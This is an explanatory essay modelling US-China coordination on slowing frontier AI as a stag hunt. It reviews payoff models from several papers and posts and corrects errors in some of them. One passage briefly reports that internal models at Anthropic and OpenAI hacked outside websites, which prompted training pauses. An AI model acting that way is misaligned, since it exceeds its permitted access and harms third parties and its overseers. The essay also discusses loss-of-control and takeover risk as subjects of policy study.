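# The stag hunt as a model of US-China coordination on slowing, deploying and jointly managing advanced AI

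## The stag hunt and the choice facing the United States and China

The stag hunt is a game in the economist's sense, a simplified situation in which each player's result depends on both players' choices. The two do best by acting together, but a player who doubts the other is safer acting alone. Political scientists have long used the game to think about arms races. More recently, analysts have used it to ask whether the United States and China could both hold back from a race to build ever more capable artificial intelligence.

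Under several proposals from 2025 and 2026, the United States and China would first slow the advance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, while putting existing systems to wide use. Later they would jointly manage the move to more advanced AI, perhaps as far as superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The formal models each cover a single step of this plan. The accounts that cover the whole plan are scenarios and draft agreements, which don't connect the steps mathematically.

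### From Rousseau's hunters to a game

Rousseau told the story in a few lines of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). He imagined an early stage of society, when people had only a crude idea of mutual commitment and gave no thought to the next day. A group sets out to catch a deer, and each man understands that he must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases and catches it, and cares little that his companions have lost their deer.

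In Rousseau's version, the hunter leaves because he is short-sighted, not because he distrusts the others. Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz later used the story to show why states with no government above them fail to achieve what they all want. Rousseau was making nearly the opposite point, that even people without foresight could cooperate for as long as a shared need lasted.

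Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets out the assumptions needed to turn the story into a game. Each hunter chooses between deer and hare. Anyone can catch a hare, whatever the others do, but nobody can catch a deer alone. A share of the deer is worth more than a hare. Each hunter's sensible choice then depends on what he believes the others will choose, so a hunter who mistrusts them may choose hare.

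Each country can hold back or race. A country's payoff is R if both hold back, T if it races while the other holds back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the other races. In the matrix below, the first entry in each cell is country A's payoff, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, R (4, 4) | S, T (0, 3) |
| **A races** | T, S (3, 0) | P, P (2, 2) |

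The game is a stag hunt when R > T ≥ P > S. R > T means that if one country holds back, the other does better by holding back too than by racing ahead. P > S means that holding back alone is worse than joining the race. T equals P in Skyrms' basic version, where a hare is worth the same whether or not the other player also hunts hare. T can also be somewhat larger than P, since a lone hare-hunter has no competition.

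The game has two stable outcomes, which game theorists call Nash equilibria, because neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. If both countries are holding back, one that switches to racing lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both are racing, one that stops alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Both countries prefer the outcome worth 4, but they can remain stuck at 2 even if both act sensibly.

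A different ranking of the same four payoffs makes a different game. Oye compares the stag hunt with four others that students of international relations use:

| Game | Ranking | What it means for the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Racing pays whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Each would like to race alone, but a mutual race is the worst outcome |
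| Deadlock | P > R | Both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Holding back is best whatever the other does |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of R and T, but that changes what an agreement has to do. In a stag hunt, a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would want to hold back too, so an agreement would only need to provide that certainty. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same government would still want to race, so an agreement would need penalties or some other way to make cheating unattractive.

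Oye also passes on a warning from Harrison Wagner, a fellow political scientist, that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before puzzling over why two states missed a common interest. The present competition between the United States and China fits a deadlock as well as it fits a stag hunt in which each expects the worst of the other. An analyst cannot tell which it is from their conduct alone, and would need to know what each government would choose if it could have a deal it trusted.

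### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a country believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff from each choice is then:

Holding back: pR + (1 − p)S

Racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Holding back is the better choice, or at least as good, when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is the gain from having held back if the rival does the same, weighted by its probability. On the right is the loss from having held back if the rival races. Solving for p gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of restraint by the rival at which restraint is a best choice:

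p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent should race, even though it likes mutual restraint best of all and thinks it the likelier course for the other side. (If both sides hold back with a probability of exactly 2/3, neither can improve on that, which makes a third equilibrium. It is unstable, because a slight shift of belief tips a player fully one way or the other.)

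In a stag hunt, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. The order guarantees only that p* lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes determine where. Oye wrote that only the order counts in a game played once, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The payoffs also determine which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two choices, this is the equilibrium whose action is best for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either one. At those odds, holding back in the example is worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant even though mutual restraint pays both players twice as much. More generally, mutual racing is risk-dominant whenever p* exceeds one half. Skyrms' own figures require even more confidence in the other player. A shared deer is worth 4, a hare always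 3 and a lone deer hunt 0, so a hunter needs to be 75 per cent sure that his partner will also hunt deer.

Theorists have disagreed about how much weight risk dominance deserves. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the idea, at first held that rational players would settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi later changed his mind and used risk dominance to choose between equilibria instead. Skyrms reports that in models of large populations, where players gradually shift toward whatever earns more and occasionally make mistakes, almost everyone hunts hare almost all of the time. He also cites experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk. Two governments that can talk, inspect and make promises differ greatly from a large population meeting at random, so the population result applies to them only loosely. The threshold applies directly, because using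 it requires only a player's four payoffs and their belief about what the other player will do.

### One state's defence, another's alarm

The political scientist Robert Jervis did most to link the stag hunt to rivalry among states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he matched mutual disarmament to the stag and an arms race to the rabbits, then listed difficulties that states have and hunters do not. A government satisfied with the status quo cannot bind its successors. States also reach beyond their borders to protect supplies and frontiers, which frightens their neighbours. And they face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

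His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts and cut off other powers' colonies. The fleet could therefore make Japan or Germany insecure even if Britain did not intend it to. AI can create the same problem, because a system that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's.

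Jervis treats the security dilemma as an addition to the stag hunt, not another name for it. The formula for p* shows how the two combine. When one country builds up for defence, its rival has reason to lower its estimate of p, because a build-up looks like racing. The rival's S may also fall, since standing still beside a stronger country is more dangerous. If S drops from 0 to −1 in the example, the threshold p* rises from 2/3 to 3/4, even as the rival's estimate of p may be falling. Jervis adds that leaders who do not understand this process read the other side's alarm as proof of hostile plans, because they believe their own weapons threaten nobody and only an aggressor would object to them.

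Jervis lists five changes that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss for the side that cooperates alone (S), smaller gains from exploiting a cooperative partner (T), higher costs when both defect (P), and a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. In the 4-3-2-0 example, raising R or S by one point, or lowering T or P by one point, happens to have the same effect, reducing the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A stronger expectation of cooperation raises p without changing the threshold.

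Jervis thought the loss from being exploited, the payoff S, was the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. Both camps wanted security, but they disagreed about how bad S would be. Much of the present argument about slowing AI is also about how bad S would be.

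### What the two countries would be choosing

The most detailed account of a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in July 2026 under the name Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. In the scenario, decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the central demand, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing one another in secret.

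In this plan, slowing down means accepting a limit that the other side can check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the arrangement. The two governments locate the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. They then set a ceiling on how capable new systems may be, and both raise it at the same time and rate. A country holds back by staying under the ceiling and races by training a system above it, whether openly or in a hidden facility.

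*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter limit, which would halt dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely, with no date attached. Many people in the industry speak more loosely of "pacing", which usually means advancing no faster than safety work can keep up. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of coordinated pacing after disclosing that internal models had hacked outside websites. Each had paused training and then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards. The Institute for Progress objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies, and wants to specify that certain limits apply if companies automate certain kinds of AI research and serious risks follow. The objection matters for the stag hunt as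 well as for the law, because two countries that define restraint differently can each believe that the other has broken its word.

Deploying means continuing to use, sell and spread the systems that the limit allows. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, argued that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. One of the interim measures he favours would reserve 80 per cent of computing power for serving customers and leave 20 per cent for research and development. If he is right about the value of existing systems, a country gives up less by slowing down than the word "slowing" implies, which makes R higher.

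"Cooperate" covers the widest range of policies. At the ambitious end, Plan A has the two countries pause together in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are on a par with the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones trustworthy before building them. It estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that this or something like it will happen. At the modest end, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that official talks remain an exchange of technical good practice on matters such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, well short of arms control. Such an exchange requires little of the trust on which a stag hunt depends, because neither country has to slow down. A joint pause requires a great deal of trust, and what happens during it would change the payoffs of any later cooperation.

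Analysts usually treat the United States and China as the hunters because each could undermine the other's restraint and few others could. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips and only a handful of factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places strongly influenced by one of them. The standard argument in Washington against slowing down alone is also that China would carry on. Limiting the model to two players helps the analysis too. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

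The stag hunt treats each country as a single player with one will, but the United States and China each contain competing companies, ministries and factions. Oye warned that such divisions can stop a state from reciprocating cooperation even when its leaders want to. The matrix also gives both players the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead in AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this could make China the more willing partner, since an enforced tie is a good result for the side that is behind.

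### The analogy in its plain form

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, brought the comparison to general readers in the *Fortune* article *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). They wrote it shortly after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee, and were replying to critics who called the decision a sell-out of national security. They argue that AI is closer to a stag hunt than a race, because countries can gain more by working together than alone. They illustrate a race with the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive at a cliff and the first to swerve loses.

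Their complaint about vocabulary has a precedent in Jervis's article. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether to build a railway toward the Persian-Afghan border. He compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned R, the outcome in which neither built. Leaving out R makes racing the default choice, and talk of an AI race that somebody must win can have the same effect.

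The "stag" in the *Fortune* essay, however, is the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat, together with the commercial gains from developing AI to mutual advantage. Two countries could secure both without slowing AI development. Babic and Wong also base the analogy on the fact that one country's use of a model does not use it up for others, though its owner can shut others out. This does not establish that R exceeds T. A government could accept it and still believe that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage over the rest, in which case T is the largest payoff and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A slowdown itself is a stag hunt only if winning the race would be worse than not racing, and the reason analysts most often give is that the winner might lose control of what it has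 built.

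## When the risk of catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt

A risk that the winner loses control of its own AI lowers T, the payoff for racing alone. If the risk is large enough, T falls below R and the race becomes a stag hunt. That threshold depends on how much victory is worth and how bad the catastrophe would be. Since 2018, several writers have tried to model these quantities in a game, but some of the games they call stag hunts have a different payoff structure.

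### Early versions

An early student essay in the Acheson Prize issue of the Yale Review of International Studies (2018) compares the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock and the stag hunt as models of the United States and China deciding whether to keep to a joint AI safety regime. Each country's payoff is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, based on its own probability estimates. Members share the regime's benefits. A country that defects keeps its share and also runs its own project, which adds a chance of benefit for itself and a chance of harm for both countries.

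Different numbers produce different games. If the benefit is 13, the harm is 7 and both sides are confident of succeeding alone, the game is deadlock. If the benefit is 10, the harm is 9 and a lone project is equally likely to turn out well or badly, the game is chicken. The essay's example of a stag hunt has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 17. According to the essay, stag hunts are likely when governments think the harm is much greater than the benefit.

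That last example is not a stag hunt. If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. A should cooperate either way, and so should B, so the game is harmony. (The essay also describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a stag hunt, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. That is true of harmony and false of a stag hunt.)

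Other numbers would not have solved the problem, because in the essay's formulas P − S always equals (T − R) − R. If the regime has any value to a country (R > 0) and racing alone is worse than staying in (T < R), then joining a race that the rival has started is also worse than staying in (P < S). This is because a country whose rival defects still keeps its full share of the regime's benefits and suffers no penalty for losing the race. In a stag hunt, fear of catastrophe must make mutual restraint attractive, and fear of losing to the rival must also make lone restraint dangerous.

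*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes a game that includes both fears, after two simpler ones. The first is an ordinary arms race. Each side loses one unit if it builds weapons, and a side with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. In the second, the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so neither side ever gains by building. In the third, if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything, and otherwise the arms race plays out as before. The third game's average payoffs are R = 0, T = −1, P = −6 and S = −10, which make it a stag hunt.

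Under Grace's rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, building is a mistake whatever the rival does. She made up the payoffs, and points out that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of some research.

The same post has a more elaborate model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. In one run, uncontrolled AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The best reply is still to put everything into safety, because making a reckless winner half-safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace calls these models flawed and says that small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. But unlike the two-choice game, they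 include the option of helping the rival avoid a catastrophe while it races.

Grace's 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that he should sprint because Bob might, and Bob would be less careful. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes whether developers are racing from whether racing is in their interest, two questions that people often confuse. Cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that takes its neighbours' hurry as proof of treasure will bring in its own horse and see no point in proposing that everyone stop.

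### A general threshold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen on the forum LessWrong, sets out a rule for when the race becomes a stag hunt. It responds to two arguments against a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too strong. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 social media post, rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He argued that a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but on the pessimists' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

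Papenhausen answers that acquiring nuclear weapons and using them are different games. Acquiring them is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country wants the bomb whether or not its rival has one. Using them is a stag hunt if both sides can retaliate. Striking a peaceful rival brings retaliation and a payoff of −2, compared with 0 for peace. If the rival strikes, a country does a little better by striking too (−4) than by refraining (−5), since it may destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons. He argues that building superintelligence resembles using nuclear weapons.

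His model of the AI race uses three quantities. W is the gain from winning and keeping control of the AI, D is the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q is the chance that it does. Losing to a rival whose AI works as intended costs W, on the assumption that the winner gains only what it takes from the loser. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, nothing happens. The payoffs are then:

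R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

A country that races alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and suffers a catastrophe, losing D, if it does not. If both countries race, each is as likely to win W as to lose it, so those outcomes cancel out and only the expected loss from catastrophe remains. A country that holds back while its rival races loses to the rival if the rival keeps control of its AI, and suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else if the rival loses control.

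For any q below 1, T is larger than P and P is larger than S. R is larger than P as soon as there is any risk at all. Only the order of R and T remains open, and R is larger when

0 > (1 − q)W − qD

qD > (1 − q)W

q > W / (W + D).

The last expression is the crossover, q*. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. With W = 10 and D = 90, for example, q* is 10 per cent:

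| q | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Crossover |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

Ash's value of 50 per cent for q* is right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, q* is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1 per cent. Papenhausen finds 99 plausible and considers nine fairly conservative, because a catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of the future and probably die out.

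The loss from defeat does not affect q*, because it changes only P and S, the payoffs when the rival races, and q* depends on R and T, the payoffs when the rival holds back. Greater fear of defeat therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a government need more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. When q is low and the loss from defeat is smaller than the gain from victory, two racing countries come out ahead on average, and both may prefer a race to a pause. With W = 10, D = 90 and a loss from defeat of 4, the game is deadlock up to a q of about 3 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10 per cent, and a stag hunt above that.

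A risk can therefore make a mutual race worse than mutual restraint without being large enough to create a stag hunt. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how risk can make a mutual race the worse outcome. Two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development earns more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each, compared with 1 each for two safe ones, so a single round is a deadlock. But unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while players who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the accumulated risk passes about 13 per cent, even though unsafe development still earns more within each round.

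### How the assumptions move the threshold

Setting R at zero means that a pause brings neither gain nor loss. If a pause is instead worth G, counting only benefits that a racing country would miss, the crossover becomes (W − G) / (W + D). In the example with W = 10 and D = 90, a pause worth 5, perhaps because it gives time to make later systems safe, lowers q* from 10 to 5 per cent. If late cures and economic growth make the pause a net loss of 10, q* rises to 20 per cent.

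The model also assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence either causes the catastrophe or prevents any later one. Papenhausen notes in a reply to a commenter that without this assumption, the game can become harmony across the whole upper range of q. A second racer then adds its own danger, so a country may do best to stay out even when its rival races.

To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose each country's AI fails independently with probability q, and either failure causes a catastrophe. With W = 10 and D = 90, the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and about 11 per cent, and is harmony above that. If a failure in the loser's AI causes a catastrophe only half the time, harmony begins at about 22 per cent. Failures with a common cause, such as a training method that both countries use, would add less danger than independent ones,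 so the game would be a stag hunt over a wider range of q.

The model also assumes that both countries share a single q. For a stag hunt, they do not have to agree on q, but each must put it above its own crossover. Suppose Washington puts it at 20 per cent and Beijing at 5, with the same W and D as before. Beijing then does better by racing whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington compares −18 for racing with −26 for standing aside, and races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though Washington would prefer that both pause.

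Governments may also believe that their own developers are more careful than the other side's. T is the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, so the only risk it includes is the one a country sees in its own project. A government that trusts its own developers enough therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma again, however reckless it thinks its rival is.

The added danger of a close race also cannot turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because it does not reduce T, the payoff from racing alone. A close race may lead both sides to cut corners, so that q is 10 per cent when both countries race and 5 per cent when one races alone. In the example, this lowers P from −4.5 to −9, but T stays at 5 and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If q rose to 20 per cent when both race, the game would be chicken.

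One commenter on the post questioned the ratio of D to W. Extinction destroys what exists now, but a winner might use much of the universe's resources for its own purposes, so W could be as large as D or larger. If W were four times D, q* would be 80 per cent. The commenter first dismissed the point because real leaders do not add up value this way, but then reconsidered because an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, though company heads might. The commenter expected officials to start considering it at about the time they took extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If so, persuading officials that superintelligence is near could raise W along with D, and q* might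 hardly change.

Papenhausen cites the heads of AI companies as evidence that decision-makers already take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it definitely above zero and probably not negligible. Papenhausen adds that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but is unsure what to make of it. In her Time essay, Grace reported a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

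These figures support the stag hunt only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as victory would be good. They also come from executives and researchers, while the decision to sign a treaty belongs to the two governments. There is much less evidence about the governments' payoffs.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, but through a different argument. They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that under those assumptions racing has three drawbacks.

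The first risk is war. If a superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing country might avoid such an attack and find a problem with each. If the rival holds off because it doesn't understand what superintelligence means, it isn't racing, so there is nobody to beat. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project this large is unlikely to stay secret. If the rival holds off because it expects to win, the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

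To defeat every other military, including those with advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system that powerful would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it. Assuming a decisive advantage therefore raises both q and D.

The third danger is concentrated power. Whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the army at home as over rivals abroad, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. In the model above, this reduces W, the value of victory. If it halves W from 10 to 5 and D stays at 90, q* falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. This argument is weaker for Beijing, where the ruling party already holds concentrated power, although its leaders might fear losing that power to whoever ran the project.

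Katzke and Futerman also show how a survival-minded state could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is on the verge of building it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States does not build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build, accepting a risk to all of humanity to avoid a larger risk to itself.

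The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar choice. Speaking of the fear that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not require governments to share Compton's view. In their example, the 20 per cent is a belief about China, which a credible agreement could change. If that figure fell below 10 per cent, even a government concerned only with its nation's survival would do better to wait.

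They then print this matrix as an example of a trust dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers contradict their description of the game. A country facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so cooperation is best whatever the other side does, and the game is harmony. Katzke and Futerman write, however, that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. They have probably printed the payoffs for lone cooperation and lone defection the wrong way round. Swapping them gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of

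p* = (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)) = 1/9.

A government would then need to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, whereas in the example about China the United States had to be more than 90 per cent sure. In that example, defeat is as bad as extinction, and loss of control is the only danger that comes from building. In the corrected matrix, racing alone is nearly as bad as a mutual race, and being left behind is only slightly worse. Those payoffs are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the winner gains complete military dominance.

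Katzke and Futerman argue that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. A shorter version of their case, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), likewise concludes that the worse a race would be, the more imperfection states can tolerate in verification. This is true if the added danger makes racing alone less attractive, but not in general, because p* depends on R − T and P − S, and the gap they describe is R − P. Payoffs of R = 10, T = 9, P = 1 and S = −9 have the same gap of 9 as the corrected matrix, yet p* is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

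Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, change the payoffs one at a time, which makes it easier to see which arguments produce a stag hunt. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They argue that a race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control, and leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. They therefore lower P from 2 to 1, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does.

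They then question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. The winner might need AI many levels ahead of its rival's, and the rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead grew that large. They therefore lower T from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to R, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that the other will hold back should still race.

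A stag hunt requires T, the payoff for racing alone, to fall a little further, below the 3 that each country gets from mutual cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that enforcement could lower T by penalizing a country that breaks an agreement. The dangers they list could also lower it. They subtract the harm from a catastrophe only from the payoff for mutual racing, but a country racing alone can also lose control of its AI. If even part of that harm were subtracted from the lone racer's payoff, T would drop below 3.

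## Models in which racing or sabotage is the rational choice

In some models, a country gains by racing alone even though it bears the harm it risks. Other models assume a race is already under way or allow each country to attack the other's AI projects. These models usually differ from the stag hunt in a single payoff or assumption.

### Two games under one title

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk. The countries choose once, simultaneously, and agree on the benefits and dangers. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI first, whatever they choose.

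That country receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. In the notation of the stag hunt:

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

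T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the payoffs run R > T > P > S, so the game is a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, though the title of their report mentions only the prisoner's dilemma.

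Some illustrative numbers, with A = 100 and x = 25 per cent, show how the game can switch:

| B | c | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 55 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | 15 | 60 | 65 | 45 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt |

Only the loser's payoff changes between the first row and the second, but that turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This could not happen in the catastrophe model, where the loss from defeat had no effect on q* because mutual restraint meant that nobody built superintelligence and so nobody could come second. In the RAND model, both countries keep building at the normal pace under mutual restraint and one of them still loses, so each has a reason to accelerate partly to avoid defeat. A slowdown that leaves open who will benefit at the end is closer to this model than to a full pause. An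 agreement to share the benefits would raise B and weaken the temptation to cheat.

Abraham and colleagues then let AGI arrive at an uncertain date. In each round there is a chance n that it does not arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from incremental progress instead. Each earns C if both keep the normal pace, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

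(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (C − F) × n / (1 − n).

The last factor is the average number of rounds before AGI, which is 4 if n is 80 per cent. In the second row of the table, the left side is 5, so mutual restraint becomes stable if the normal pace earns at least 1.25 more per round than accelerating alone. This could happen if a dash for AGI took chips and engineers away from products that customers already want. In the first row, if a lone accelerator earned over 1.25 more per round than at the normal pace, the game would no longer be a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues list a distant arrival date among the things that make cooperation easier, but this is true only if C is larger than F.

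Two simplifications limit what the model can show about a slowdown. Accelerating changes who reaches AGI first but not when, so the model leaves out the extra time that a slowdown is meant to buy. The cost c is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country incurs c whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of winning, so P is always larger than S. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. If the added danger were large enough, a country would do better not to accelerate when its rival does.

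### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan (2025), reaches a much bleaker result from similar assumptions. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes almost everything, the second gets about nothing, and a catastrophe strikes both. Each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the loss doesn't affect the comparison between going first and going second. In most investment models, by contrast, a large possible loss is a reason to wait until the uncertainty clears.

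The players therefore deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe enlarges the region, because it makes deployment worse without giving anyone a reason to wait. He argues that a smaller disaster along the way would not stop the race either, because the prize for winning would remain. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version for policymakers that includes a comparison with normal markets, where nobody would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

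The payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* show where this cancellation occurs and where it does not:

P − S = (1 − q)W

R − T = qD − (1 − q)W

D, the size of the catastrophe, appears only in the second line. If W = 10 and q = 20 per cent, raising D from 90 to 900 leaves the advantage of joining a race over standing aside at 8, but increases the advantage of mutual restraint over racing alone from 10 to 172. The danger can therefore be a very strong reason to stop, but only if the rival would stop too.

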